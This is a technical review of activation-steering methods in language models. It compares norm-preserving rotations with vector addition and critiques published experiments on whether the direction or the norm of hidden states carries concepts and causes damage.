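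### Ways to steer without changing the norm

The simplest remedy is to add the vector and then rescale the result to its old length:

$$h' = r\,\frac{h + \alpha s}{\|h + \alpha s\|}.$$

This keeps the norm, but tokens still turn by different angles. To control the angle as well, write the state's direction as $u = c\,s + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;v$, where $v$ is a unit vector at right angles to $s$ that carries everything else in the state. A rotation to a target cosine $\gamma$ is then

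$$h' = r\left(\gamma\, s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; v\right).$$

Aparin and Gaintseva call this operation spherical steering, but the method that introduced the name is slightly different. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate each state by a fraction $t$ of its angle $\theta = \arccos c$ to the steering direction:

$$h' = r\left(\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,u + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,s\right).$$

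With $t = 0.5$, a state at 90 degrees to $s$ ends at 45 degrees (cosine 0.71), and a state at 60 degrees ends at 30 degrees (cosine 0.87), so this version doesn't give every token the same cosine.

These rotations take place in the plane that contains $h$ and $s$, which differs from state to state. In Angular Steering, Vu and Nguyen use one fixed plane for all states. Its first axis $b_1$ is the steering direction, which they choose from candidates extracted at different layers. The second axis $b_2$ comes from the main direction in which those candidates vary, after removal of its part along $b_1$. If $p$ is the part of $h$ that lies in the plane, rotating it to the angle $\phi$ gives

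$$h' = h - p + \|p\|\,(\cos\phi\; b_1 + \sin\phi\; b_2).$$

Rotating a state by $\phi$ in a plane changes only the part of it that lies in that plane, which limits how far the state can turn. If a state has norm 20 and its part in the plane has length 6, no choice of $\phi$ can raise its cosine with $s$ above 0.3. Turning the part in the plane by 180 degrees turns the whole state by only 35 degrees.

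Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation to the output of each normalisation layer, just before it enters an attention block or MLP. Preserving the norm is important there because the activation isn't normalised again before the component computes its output.

Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, start from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate desirable from undesirable activations. Let $w$ be the probe's weight vector. If the probe classes a state as undesirable, the method first reflects it across the boundary between the two classes:

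$$\dot h = \left(I - \frac{2\,w w^\top}{w^\top w}\right) h.$$

The reflection has the same norm as $h$, and its cosine with $w$ has the same size but the opposite sign. A small network then predicts the angle $\phi$ by which the state should turn. If $\psi$ is the angle between $h$ and $\dot h$, the final state is

$$h' = \frac{\sin\phi}{\sin\psi}\,\dot h + \frac{\sin(\psi - \phi)}{\sin\psi}\,h.$$

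Since $\dot h$ differs from $h$ only by a multiple of $w$, this is again a rotation in the plane spanned by the state $h$ and a fixed direction $w$. The network sets a separate angle for each state.

The Angular Steering formula preserves the norm if its two axes are unit vectors at right angles. Pythagoras' theorem then gives $\|h'\|^2 = \|h - p\|^2 + \|p\|^2 = \|h\|^2$, where $h$ is the original state, $p$ is the part of it in the plane, and $h'$ is the edited state. If the axes had a cosine of 0.5 instead, the new part in the plane would be 22 per cent too long at $\phi = 45$ degrees. A researcher can catch such an error by measuring the norm after the edit. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) claims that the formula does not preserve the norm. The proof assumes that the state should stay the same at $\phi = 0$, and shows that it usually changes. But $\phi$ is the position where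 the part in the plane ends up, not the amount it turns, so the state should usually change, and it can do so without changing its norm.

### Comparisons that changed more than the norm

Several of these methods outperform ordinary addition, and their inventors partly credit norm preservation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Pham and Nguyen's method raised the multiple-choice accuracy of Llama2-7B-Chat from 29.6 to 51.8 per cent. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which adds fixed vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, reached 33.7 per cent.

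Pham and Nguyen also tested the reflection without the predicted angle. This preserves the norm just as well, but accuracy was 30.1 per cent, almost the same as without steering. In Llama 3 and Mistral, the reflection alone scored slightly below the unaltered models. Preserving the norm was therefore not enough to produce the gain, most of which depended on the predicted angles.

The Householder method left the perplexity of Llama2-7B-Chat on Wikipedia text at 13.7 (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better). ITI raised it to 14.2 at the recommended strength and to 134 at about three times that strength. This is weak evidence about the norm, because the Householder method edits only activations that its probe classifies as undesirable, and it may leave most activations on this text unchanged.

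You et al. also compare methods that differ in several ways. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their rotation raised the average of three TruthfulQA scores from 38.2 to 53.2, whereas contrastive activation addition raised it to 40.5. But their method has a gate that leaves a state unchanged if its cosine with $s$ is above a threshold. The method rotates the other states further the more they point away from $s$, while contrastive activation addition treats every state the same way.

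The second comparison had no gate and matched rotation and addition by the drop in effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions a set of activations occupies. Rotation gave 8 to 10 per cent higher accuracy for the same drop. This is better evidence for rotation, but the two methods still turn individual tokens by different angles, so the advantage may not come from the norm.

Strong rotation can ruin a model's answers even when the norm stays constant. You and colleagues increased the maximum rotation in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 50 to 100 per cent of the way to $s$, and the share of informative answers fell from 92 to 12 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, answer quality fell sharply once rotation exceeded 60 per cent without the gate, but stayed stable with it. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation in two 3-billion-parameter models, the models often produced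 incoherent text over a wide range of angles. Rotating only the activations with a positive projection on $s$ gave more coherent text. In these experiments, selecting which states to rotate protected the models.

More recent comparisons have the same difficulty. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) matches gated rotation to addition by their effect on neutral text, but cautions that part of its result mixes the geometry of rotation with the effect of the gate. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (2026) reports that a spherical update handled harmful prompts better than a matched additive one. An additive step at right angles to the state turns it less than a rotation whose arc has the same length. When that length equals the norm of the state, addition turns the state by 45 degrees and rotation by about 57. Matching the two by step length would therefore leave both the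 norm and the angle different.

### Matching the angle exactly

To isolate the norm, addition and rotation must give each token the same direction. Adding $\alpha s$ doesn't affect the part of the state at right angles to $s$, whose length is $r\sqrt{1-c^2}$. If the new state has norm $r'$ and cosine $\gamma$, the length of this part must also equal $r'\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. Therefore

$$\frac{r'}{r} = \frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}.$$

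The strength that reaches this cosine is

$$\alpha = r\left(\gamma\,\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right),$$

which differs for each token. Aparin and Gaintseva call this matched addition. Rescaling the result to the old norm would give exactly the rotation to cosine $\gamma$, so the two operations differ only in length.

The table gives the consequences for a state that starts at right angles to $s$, with lengths as multiples of its original norm.

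| Target cosine | Turn | Norm after matched addition | Length of the original content after rotation | Perturbation size, addition | Perturbation size, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 44° | 1.40 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

At a cosine of 0.3 or less, matched addition and rotation are almost the same operation. At 0.7, addition lengthens the state by 40 per cent and leaves its original content intact, while rotation keeps the norm and shrinks the original content to 71 per cent of its length. Addition also moves the state farther, so if damage depended only on that distance, addition would do more damage.

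### What the norm and direction of ordinary states reveal

Aparin and Gaintseva used this match to compare steering methods in seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered at a single layer, three quarters of the way up each network, and at every token position. The concepts came from four datasets: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, CivilComments for toxicity, and SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment. For each one, they computed $s$ from 256 pairs of positive and negative examples.

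The table gives the norm's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) at the steering layer for ten collections of text, measured before steering.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 221% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 479% | 11.0% |
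| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 126% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140% | 12.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 100% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 150% | 15.7% |

The very large values for all prompt tokens come mainly from the first few positions. The last prompt token varies less, except in Gemma, where the variation ranged from 17 per cent on medical questions to 88 per cent on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to the extra normalisation that Gemma applies to each component's output.

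Pham and Nguyen found roughly constant norms within each layer of two Llama models and one Mistral model, and concluded that an editing method should keep them constant. The Gemma results show that this pattern doesn't hold for every model. Rotation doesn't depend on it, though, because rotation preserves each token's own norm even when norms differ between tokens.

To test whether the norm carries the concepts, Aparin and Gaintseva trained separate linear probes on the raw activation, the activation divided by its norm, and the norm alone. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, dividing by the norm changed the probe's accuracy by less than one percentage point. For SST-2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 92.5 per cent on raw activations and 92.4 per cent on normalised ones. Probes on the norm alone scored between 45 and 58 per cent, where guessing would give about 50.

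In the Llama and Qwen models, the agreement between raw and normalised activations is not very informative, because the norms vary by less than 10 per cent at the last prompt token. Dividing by them is almost the same as dividing every activation by a constant. Gemma is a harder test because its norms vary much more, and the agreement holds there too. However, its probes were weaker, with accuracies of 58 to 75 per cent on raw activations.

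The norm-only probes are more direct evidence, although a linear probe on one number can only test whether the norm is above or below some threshold. It would miss a concept that made the norm unusually large in some cases and unusually small in others. You et al. report a similar result for TruthfulQA, where the mean norms for correct and incorrect answers differed by less than 1 per cent at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For these concepts, the direction contains nearly all the information that a linear probe can use.

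### Comparing operations at the same angle

The main experiments compared six operations:

| Operation | Result | Keeps the norm? | Same cosine for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | $h + \alpha s$ | No | No |
| Rescaled addition | $r\,(h + \alpha s)/\lVert h + \alpha s\rVert$ | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | $h + \alpha s$, with $\alpha$ computed for each token | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a target cosine | $r\,(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v)$ | Yes | Yes |
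| Rotation by a fixed angle | $r\,(\cos\theta' s + \sin\theta' v)$, with $\theta' = \max(\theta - \Delta\theta,\, 0)$ | Yes | No |
| Scaled rotation | $\beta r\,(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v)$ | Only if $\beta = 1$ | Yes |

Aparin and Gaintseva used target cosines of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For operations that don't give every token the same cosine, they searched for the strength at which the average cosine reached the target. They then measured success at the steering task, perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages relative to the unsteered model, and accuracy on 300 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

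Matched addition and rotation had similar effects at small angles. At large angles, rotation led to much higher perplexity and usually lower MMLU accuracy than addition, while average task success was similar. Addition therefore did less damage despite its larger perturbation size, and since the direction was the same, the difference must come from the norm.

Plain and rescaled addition also produce the same direction and differ only in norm, but here perplexity and task success stayed close at most strengths. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that rescaling after addition isn't a reliable way to make steering more stable. In a later summary, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) say that rescaling made generation worse, a stronger claim than the small differences in the paper support.

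It is unclear why the norm matters so much in one pair of operations and so little in the other. At an average cosine of 0.7, plain addition should also lengthen a typical state by about 40 per cent. One difference is that plain addition turns very long states less. If the first token has 14 times the usual norm, adding a vector that turns an ordinary state by 44 degrees turns the first token's state by only 4 degrees, whereas both operations with a target cosine still turn it by 44. Repeating the comparisons without steering the first position would show whether this contributes to the discrepancy.

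Rescaled addition and rotation by a fixed angle both preserve the norm and had the same average cosine, but at large angles the fixed rotation led to much higher perplexity. The difference must come from how the rotation was distributed over tokens, since rescaled addition turns long states less than short ones, while fixed rotation turns them all by the same angle. Matching two methods on average cosine is therefore not enough, even when both preserve the norm.

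In another test, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the norm and the cosine with $s$ fixed and changed the rest of the state. They turned $v$ by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) towards another direction at right angles to $s$. Perplexity rose by a factor of about 1.2, or 1.3 to 1.4 when the new direction was one along which activations vary a lot. These figures come from only eight completed conditions, but they suggest that a change of direction unrelated to the concept can harm the model even if the norm doesn't change.

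### Changing only the norm

Scaled rotation measures the effect of the norm most directly, because $\beta$ changes only the length of the state. The table gives perplexity relative to the unsteered model, with the average percentage-point change in task success in brackets.

| Target cosine | $\beta = 0.9$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 1.1$ | $\beta = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 (+2.03) | 1.10 (+1.59) | 1.11 (+1.15) | 1.12 (+0.84) |
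| 0.3 | 1.76 (+6.53) | 1.71 (+6.03) | 1.69 (+6.20) | 1.69 (+6.02) |
| 0.5 | 9.82 (+6.65) | 7.98 (+6.72) | 6.88 (+7.10) | 6.21 (+7.33) |
| 0.7 | 262.5 (+2.34) | 151.8 (+3.45) | 107.2 (+3.94) | 83.5 (+4.83) |

At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the state by 20 per cent improved perplexity by a factor of 1.8, but task success varied by only 2.5 points over the whole range of $\beta$. Aparin and Gaintseva take this to mean that the angle controls the concept and the norm controls stability.

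However, the model is still badly damaged at this angle. Its perplexity is 83.5 times the normal level, so it can hardly predict ordinary text. The angle has a much larger effect than the norm. With the norm held constant, increasing the cosine from 0.5 to 0.7 raises perplexity 19-fold. Lengthening the state by 20 per cent removes only about 12 per cent of the damage at either cosine, if we measure damage by the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss per token.

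The norm matters even less at useful angles. Steering to a cosine of 0.3 raises task success by about 6 points and perplexity 1.7-fold, and varying $\beta$ between 1 and 1.2 changes that rise in perplexity by about 1 per cent. Raising the cosine from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers task success and increases perplexity further. The norm therefore has its largest effect when the steering is too strong to be useful.

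The results clearly support the claim that the norm hardly affects the concept only at cosines of 0.3 and 0.5, where the gain from steering is 6 to 7 points and varies by 0.5 and 0.7 points respectively. At a cosine of 0.7, the variation of 2.5 points is small compared with the task scores, but the gain roughly doubles, from 2.3 to 4.8 points, between the smallest and largest $\beta$. At a cosine of 0.1, the gain more than halves as $\beta$ increases.

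At a cosine of 0.7, the largest $\beta$ gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 folds that Aparin and Gaintseva count, although seven models, four datasets and two folds should give only 56. The trend also holds for the 70-billion-parameter model, where perplexity fell from 453 to 282 times the baseline as $\beta$ increased. Perplexity was still falling at $\beta = 1.2$, so the best length for strong steering may be greater. Matched addition from a cosine of 0 corresponds to $\beta = 1.4$, which is outside the tested range.

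All these results come from one layer per model, one random seed and one way of computing the steering direction. Steering near the top of a network may understate the effect of the norm, because fewer later components add their outputs to the state. Two of the four concepts are versions of sentiment, and Aparin and Gaintseva caution that more complex behaviours could have a different geometry.

### More capacity, or less influence from later layers?

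Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm determines how much information a token's state can hold. On this account, strong steering at a fixed norm leaves too little of the state's length for the rest of the context, and increasing the norm makes room for both the steering and the context.

A longer state does not let the next component read more, because normalisation removes the factor $\beta$ from the component's input. At a cosine of 0.7, the original content makes up 71 per cent of the length of the normalised vector whatever the value of $\beta$.

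The norm can still matter because later components add their outputs to the state. Lengthening the state by 20 per cent is equivalent to keeping its length and reducing all those outputs by 17 per cent. The experiment's result therefore means that, after a very large rotation, models predicted ordinary text better when the last quarter of their layers contributed less.

There are at least two possible reasons. A strongly rotated state is probably off-distribution, so later components may respond to it with harmful outputs, which a longer state would dilute. Alternatively, the outputs may be reasonable but too large compared with the original content, which rotation has shrunk. Lengthening the state would then restore the balance. The second explanation is partly consistent with the capacity account, since in both the original content has lost too much of its length.

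The two explanations imply different best values of $\beta$. If the problem is the balance, the best $\beta$ should be the one that restores the original content's length, $\sqrt{1-c^2}/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, which is at most 1.05 for a target cosine of 0.3 and 1.15 for a target of 0.5. But for the 0.3 target, $\beta = 1.2$ gave the lowest perplexity in 40 of 70 folds and $\beta = 1.1$ in only 15. For the 0.5 target, $\beta = 1.2$ was best in 62 folds, though the balance explanation implies that 1.1 and 1.2 should perform similarly. The results favour the harmful-outputs explanation only modestly, because the differences for the 0.3 target are tiny and the test used just four values of $\beta$.

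A patching experiment could decide between them:

1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary text and record the output of every component above the steering layer.
2. Rotate the states to a cosine of 0.7, let the later components compute their outputs as usual, and measure perplexity for values of $\beta$ from 1 to 2.
3. Repeat the second step, but add the recorded outputs to the stream instead of the newly computed ones.

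If lengthening helps because it dilutes harmful outputs, the benefit should disappear in the third step, since the recorded outputs come from an undisturbed run. If it helps because it restores the original content, the benefit should remain and peak near $\beta = 1.4$. For a state that started at right angles to $s$, that value makes the final state equal to the unsteered state plus the steering vector.

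## Which does more damage, disturbing the direction or disturbing the norm?

Steering experiments change the direction on purpose and then test whether the norm matters too. A more direct comparison is to disturb each separately, by the same distance and without targeting a concept, and measure how much the model's performance drops. In most of the models researchers have tested, disturbing the direction does more damage to next-token prediction. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, found this too, but disturbing the norm did more damage to grammar, and they concluded that direction and norm have partly separate roles. We would expect the prediction result from normalisation, but the conclusion about separate roles is much less secure.

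### Matching a rotation to a rescaling

Doubling a state of norm 20 moves it a distance of 20, while rotating it by 10 degrees moves it only 3.5. If the doubling did more damage, that might be only because it was the larger change. Vardhan and Teja therefore fix the perturbation size $\delta$ and compute the rescaling and the rotation that each produce it.

Multiplying $h$ by $\alpha$ moves it a distance of $|1-\alpha|\,r$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

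$$\alpha = 1 \pm \frac{\delta}{r}.$$

For the rotation, they draw a random unit vector $v$ at right angles to $h$ and set $h' = r(\cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,v)$. The squared distance between $h$ and $h'$ is $r^2 + r^2 - 2r^2\cos\theta$. Setting this equal to $\delta^2$ gives

$$\theta = \arccos\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2r^2}\right).$$

For a norm of 20 and a displacement of 5, the radial perturbation multiplies the state by 0.75 or 1.25, and the angular perturbation rotates it by 14.4 degrees.

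Disturbing the direction should do more damage than disturbing the norm, because the next block's computation in a pre-norm transformer depends far more on direction than on scale, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes. Rescaling a state acts only by changing how large later additions to the stream are relative to that state. Multiplying the state by 0.75 has the same effect as making all later outputs at that token 33 per cent larger, and multiplying it by 1.25 is equivalent to making them 20 per cent smaller.

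### Opposite results for prediction and grammar

The main experiments used Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per state. Vardhan and Teja perturbed every token position at each of layers 8 to 15, where norms typically range from 15 to 25. They randomly chose whether each radial perturbation lengthened or shortened the state, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

They measured the loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. Before any perturbation, it was 4.107 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms). To test grammar, they used 200 minimal pairs from the BLiMP benchmark. Each pair contains a correct sentence and a copy with an error in subject-verb agreement, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The unperturbed model passed on 89.5 per cent of the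 pairs.

| Displacement | Rise in loss, radial | Rise in loss, angular | Ratio | Fall in agreement accuracy, radial | Fall in agreement accuracy, angular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 | | |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 | | |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 | 20.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 | 33.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 | 36.0 points | 22.1 points |
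| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 | | |

The ratio of 42.9 applies to only one displacement, so we can learn little from it about the network in general. Between displacements of 1 and 5, the radial damage grows about 80-fold and the angular damage tenfold, so the ratio depends heavily on the displacement. It is also imprecise, because the radial damage of 0.009 has a standard error of 0.002. But the angular damage is larger in every row, so we can be confident that disturbing the direction does more damage here.

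The difference in grammar accuracy is also too large to be chance. At a displacement of 5, the two accuracies differ by nearly 19 points, and with 200 pairs the sampling error of each is only about 3 points.

### Eight perturbations in a row

The two perturbations move the state equally far only at layer 8, where they are first applied. Each later layer receives an already perturbed state, and Vardhan and Teja perturb it again. With a displacement of 5 per layer, the angular runs were 8.2 from the unperturbed state at layer 9 and 35.9 from it at layer 15. The radial runs were 5.8 and 12.7 from it at the same layers.

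The angular figure is larger than repeated rotation alone would produce. Random rotations in a space of 1,024 dimensions are nearly independent, so their cosines multiply. Eight rotations of 14.4 degrees give a total cosine of $0.969^8 = 0.78$, or a turn of 39 degrees, which displaces a vector of norm 20 by about 13. The rest must come from the layers, which computed different outputs from the rotated states. For comparison, two vectors of norm 25 at right angles are 35.4 apart, so by layer 15 the perturbed state may have had little in common with the original direction. The row labelled 5 compares a nearly total loss of direction with a moderate change of norm.

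Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that the two displacements no longer match downstream, and take the faster growth of the angular one as further evidence that networks handle the two kinds of error differently. This is reasonable, but the relative gap opens almost entirely while the perturbations continue. From layer 15 to the last layer, the angular displacement grows 3.4-fold, to 123.8, and the radial displacement grows 3.1-fold, to 38.9. Since norms usually grow with depth, much of this later growth may be ordinary.

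A single perturbation often fades in later layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected one steering vector and found that the cosine between the altered and unaltered streams returned towards 1 over the following layers, while the component along the injected vector decayed exponentially. Perturbing Pythia at only one layer would show how much of the damage depends on preventing this recovery.

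Another problem is that large radial perturbations can change the direction as well as the norm. The formula for $\alpha$ requires $\delta$ to be smaller than the norm. Vardhan and Teja state that this holds throughout, but a displacement of 20 exceeds many norms in their range of 15 to 25. For a norm of 15, the shortening branch gives $\alpha = -0.33$, which reverses the state's direction. Smaller displacements can cause the same problem when they are repeated. Ignoring what the layers add in between, two reductions of 10 or four reductions of 5 bring a norm of 20 to zero. The radial columns therefore probably include some changes of direction in the lower rows of the table.

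The angular damage levels off at about 7.7 nats, with the perturbed models doing worse than random guessing. Guessing uniformly from Pythia's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats, while the total loss under angular perturbation is 11.2 nats at a displacement of 10 and 11.9 at 20. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and these models are worse than random because they are confident in wrong tokens. Vardhan and Teja's suggestion that a model can't do worse than random guessing therefore doesn't explain why the damage levels off.

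The levelling off has a simpler explanation. At a displacement of 15, each rotation turns a state of norm 20 by 44 degrees, and eight of them together turn it by 86 degrees even if the layers don't respond. Almost nothing of the original direction is left, so larger rotations can remove little more of it.

### What a double dissociation can establish

The argument that direction and norm have separate roles is based on double dissociation, a pattern used in neuropsychology. If one patient can no longer do task A but can still do task B, and another patient has the opposite problem, the two tasks probably don't depend on a single shared ability. In Pythia, rotation hurts prediction more than rescaling does, while rescaling hurts agreement more.

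*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a proof, credited to Schmidt and Biafora, that a single underlying process can't explain why one measure is higher in condition 2 than in condition 1 while another is lower, provided that neither measure ever falls when the process increases. The rise in the first measure would mean that the process had increased, and the fall in the second would mean that it had decreased, but it can't have done both.

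If loss and agreement errors both increase with the dose, the proof applied to Pythia rules out that a rotation is just a stronger dose of the same disturbance as a rescaling. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, warned that a single process can be constructed to mimic a double dissociation. They proposed a stricter criterion, in which the two measures rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. The Pythia results also meet this criterion. Increasing the displacement from 5 to 10 makes both measures worse. But an angular perturbation of 5 raises the loss more than a radial perturbation of 10 does (3.76 against 3.26 nats), while it lowers agreement accuracy less (1.6 against 33.5 points).

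So the two perturbations differ in kind, but it doesn't follow that the network uses the norm for grammar. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that double dissociations can emerge in connectionist networks that have no separable components. Transformers give a more specific reason for caution. Their components take normalised states as input, so disturbing the norm alone can do harm only by changing the direction of states in later layers.

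Another difference is that loss depends on the probability of every token, whereas the result on a minimal pair depends only on the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities. Suppose that the correct and incorrect sentences have log-probabilities of −30 and −34. A perturbation that lowers both by 20 greatly increases the loss, but the correct sentence remains more probable. Lowering only the correct sentence's log-probability by 5 increases the loss much less but reverses the answer. At a displacement of 5, the rotated model's perplexity on ordinary text rises from 61 to about 2,600, yet the model still passes 87.9 per cent of the agreement pairs. A simple explanation is that most of the damage is common to both sentences and cancels when they are compared.

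The random draws could then matter a great deal. If they lengthened the state for one sentence of a pair and shortened it for the other, the rescaling itself would create a difference between the two sentences. Using the same draws for both sentences, and reporting lengthening and shortening separately, would show whether this contributes to the 20.4 points.

### Random rotations miss most features

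A third explanation for the dissociation is that a random rotation barely changes any particular feature. If a single direction represents whether the subject is singular or plural, one rotation of 14.4 degrees multiplies the state's projection on it by 0.97 and adds a random amount of about $5/\sqrt{1024} \approx 0.16$. This would have little effect on a model that needs only this projection to choose between "run" and "runs". Predicting every next word in a Wikipedia sentence requires many features at once, so the accumulated noise is more likely to disturb some of them.

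A rotation of the same size that deliberately moved the state along the singular-plural direction could damage agreement far more, so the 1.6-point figure doesn't show how much agreement depends on direction in general. Vardhan and Teja say the effect of rotating towards known features is an open question.

The effect of a rotation also depends heavily on the direction a state is rotated towards. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated states at an early layer towards many different directions without changing the norm. In their main model, Gemma-2-9B, predictions were up to about 70 times as sensitive to rotation towards the most responsive directions as towards the least responsive. That range is wider than the largest gap between rotation and rescaling in Pythia-410M, and a single figure for "angular damage" averages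 over it.

They also compared pure directions with mixtures. For each pair of directions, they found the angle at which the effect on a late layer crossed a threshold, first for each direction alone and then for combinations. They fitted the results with

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1,$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the threshold angles of the two pure directions, $\varphi$ sets the mixture, and $\alpha$ is the mixture's own threshold angle. If $p = 2$, pure directions have no special status. If $p$ is larger, a mixture has to go further before it has the same effect.

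The median $p$ was 2.30 for directions that contrast two concepts, such as male and female subjects, and 2.02 for both random directions and differences between randomly paired activations. When two directions are equally sensitive, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture has to go about 5 per cent further than either one alone, measured by $\sin\alpha$. The effect is small, but exponents above 2 appeared in all six models tested. They also appeared when vectors were added without restoring the norm, so the result is not a by-product of holding the norm fixed.

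### Repairing attention and LayerNorm

Vardhan and Teja also tried to trace how each kind of damage spreads. They recorded the outputs of the attention blocks in an unperturbed run and inserted them into a perturbed one. With a displacement of 5, this undid 28.4 per cent of the angular damage to the loss and 15.2 per cent of the radial damage. Doing the same with the outputs of the normalisation layers in layers 8 to 15 undid 13.7 per cent of the angular damage and 29.9 per cent of the radial damage. They therefore propose that a substantial part of the angular damage spreads through attention, and part of the radial damage through LayerNorm. They stress that each pathway accounts for only about 30 per cent of the damage, and that the rest probably spreads through MLPs and residual connections.

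The crossover appears only when recovery is measured as a percentage of the damage. Restoring attention recovered 1.03 nats of the angular damage and 0.10 nats of the radial damage, while restoring LayerNorm recovered 0.49 and 0.20 nats, respectively. Both repairs recovered more in the rotated model because it had more damage to repair.

Restoring LayerNorm doesn't isolate a pathway for the norm either. In Pythia, the attention blocks and MLPs take input only from normalisation layers, so restoring their unperturbed inputs in layers 8 to 15 also restores their unperturbed outputs. This repair includes the attention repair for those layers and repairs the MLPs as well. Any remaining damage comes from the perturbations themselves, which stay in the residual stream and reach layer 16.

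It is odd, then, that the more complete repair recovered less for rotations. Perhaps the MLPs partly cancel a rotation when their inputs contain it, and feeding them unperturbed inputs prevents this. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it would fit the recovery from single perturbations in other models.

It is also unclear why repairing attention helped more in later layers. Restoring attention in layers 12 to 15 recovered 25.0 per cent of the damage, compared with 6.4 per cent for layers 8 to 11. Vardhan and Teja infer that directional information matters more to attention in later layers. But the perturbations accumulate, so the later layers also had much larger errors to repair.

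### Parse depth and parts of speech

To explain why rescaling harms agreement, Vardhan and Teja looked for grammatical information in the norm. They found a correlation of 0.142 between a token's norm and its parse depth, the number of steps from the word to the root of the sentence's parse tree. Radial perturbation reduced the correlation to 0.036, while angular perturbation reduced it only to 0.126. They conclude that the norm encodes a word's structural position and that agreement depends on this information.

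A correlation of 0.142 explains about 2 per cent of the variance. The p-value, below $10^{-45}$, shows that the correlation isn't zero, but with thousands of tokens even a weak correlation can produce a tiny p-value. The drop under radial perturbation is close to guaranteed, because adding random noise to a quantity weakens its correlation with everything else. If norms have a standard deviation of 3 and the perturbations add independent noise with a standard deviation of 12, every correlation with the norm falls by 76 per cent, whether or not the model uses the norm. Angular perturbation leaves the norm unchanged by design, so the correlation survives. Neither result shows that a later component reads parse depth from the norm.

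The probes give little support to the idea either. A linear probe identified a word's part of speech with 82.3 per cent accuracy from whole states, 81.6 per cent from directions alone and 29.7 per cent from norms alone, where guessing would give 16.7 per cent. Vardhan and Teja interpret this to mean that the direction stores the word's category, while the norm affects how the model uses that information.

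In their results for separate layers, the average accuracy over seven layers was 91.6 per cent for whole states, 79.9 for directions and 26.1 for norms, so removing the norm lowered accuracy by 11.7 points instead of 0.7. In contrast, Aparin and Gaintseva found a difference of less than one point for every concept and model they probed. It would be surprising if the norm added 12 points when it is barely informative alone, with norm-only probes scoring below 20 per cent in layers 8, 12 and 16. The drop more likely comes from how the probes were fitted. Dividing by the norm makes the inputs about 20 times smaller, and a probe with a penalty on large weights may then fit them less well.

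### Larger models and other architectures

In Pythia-1.4B, the ratio of angular to radial damage was 56.8 at a displacement of 2, 24.4 at 5 and 6.0 at 10. These ratios are higher than the smaller model's at the same displacements, and Vardhan and Teja cautiously suggest that direction may matter more as models grow. But the larger model's ratio at a displacement of 5 is almost the same as the smaller model's at 2 (24.4 and 23.2), and its ratio at 10 is almost the same as the smaller model's at 5 (6.0 and 5.4). This would happen if the larger model's activation norms were 2 to 2.5 times as large, making the same displacement relatively smaller. Expressing displacements as a fraction of the norm would settle whether this explains the difference.

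The attention repair gave a similar result in Pythia-1.4B, recovering 23.8 per cent of the angular damage and 2.0 per cent of the radial damage. Rotation also made attention weights more spread out in Pythia-410M, another sign of disrupted attention, but it made them slightly more concentrated in Pythia-1.4B.

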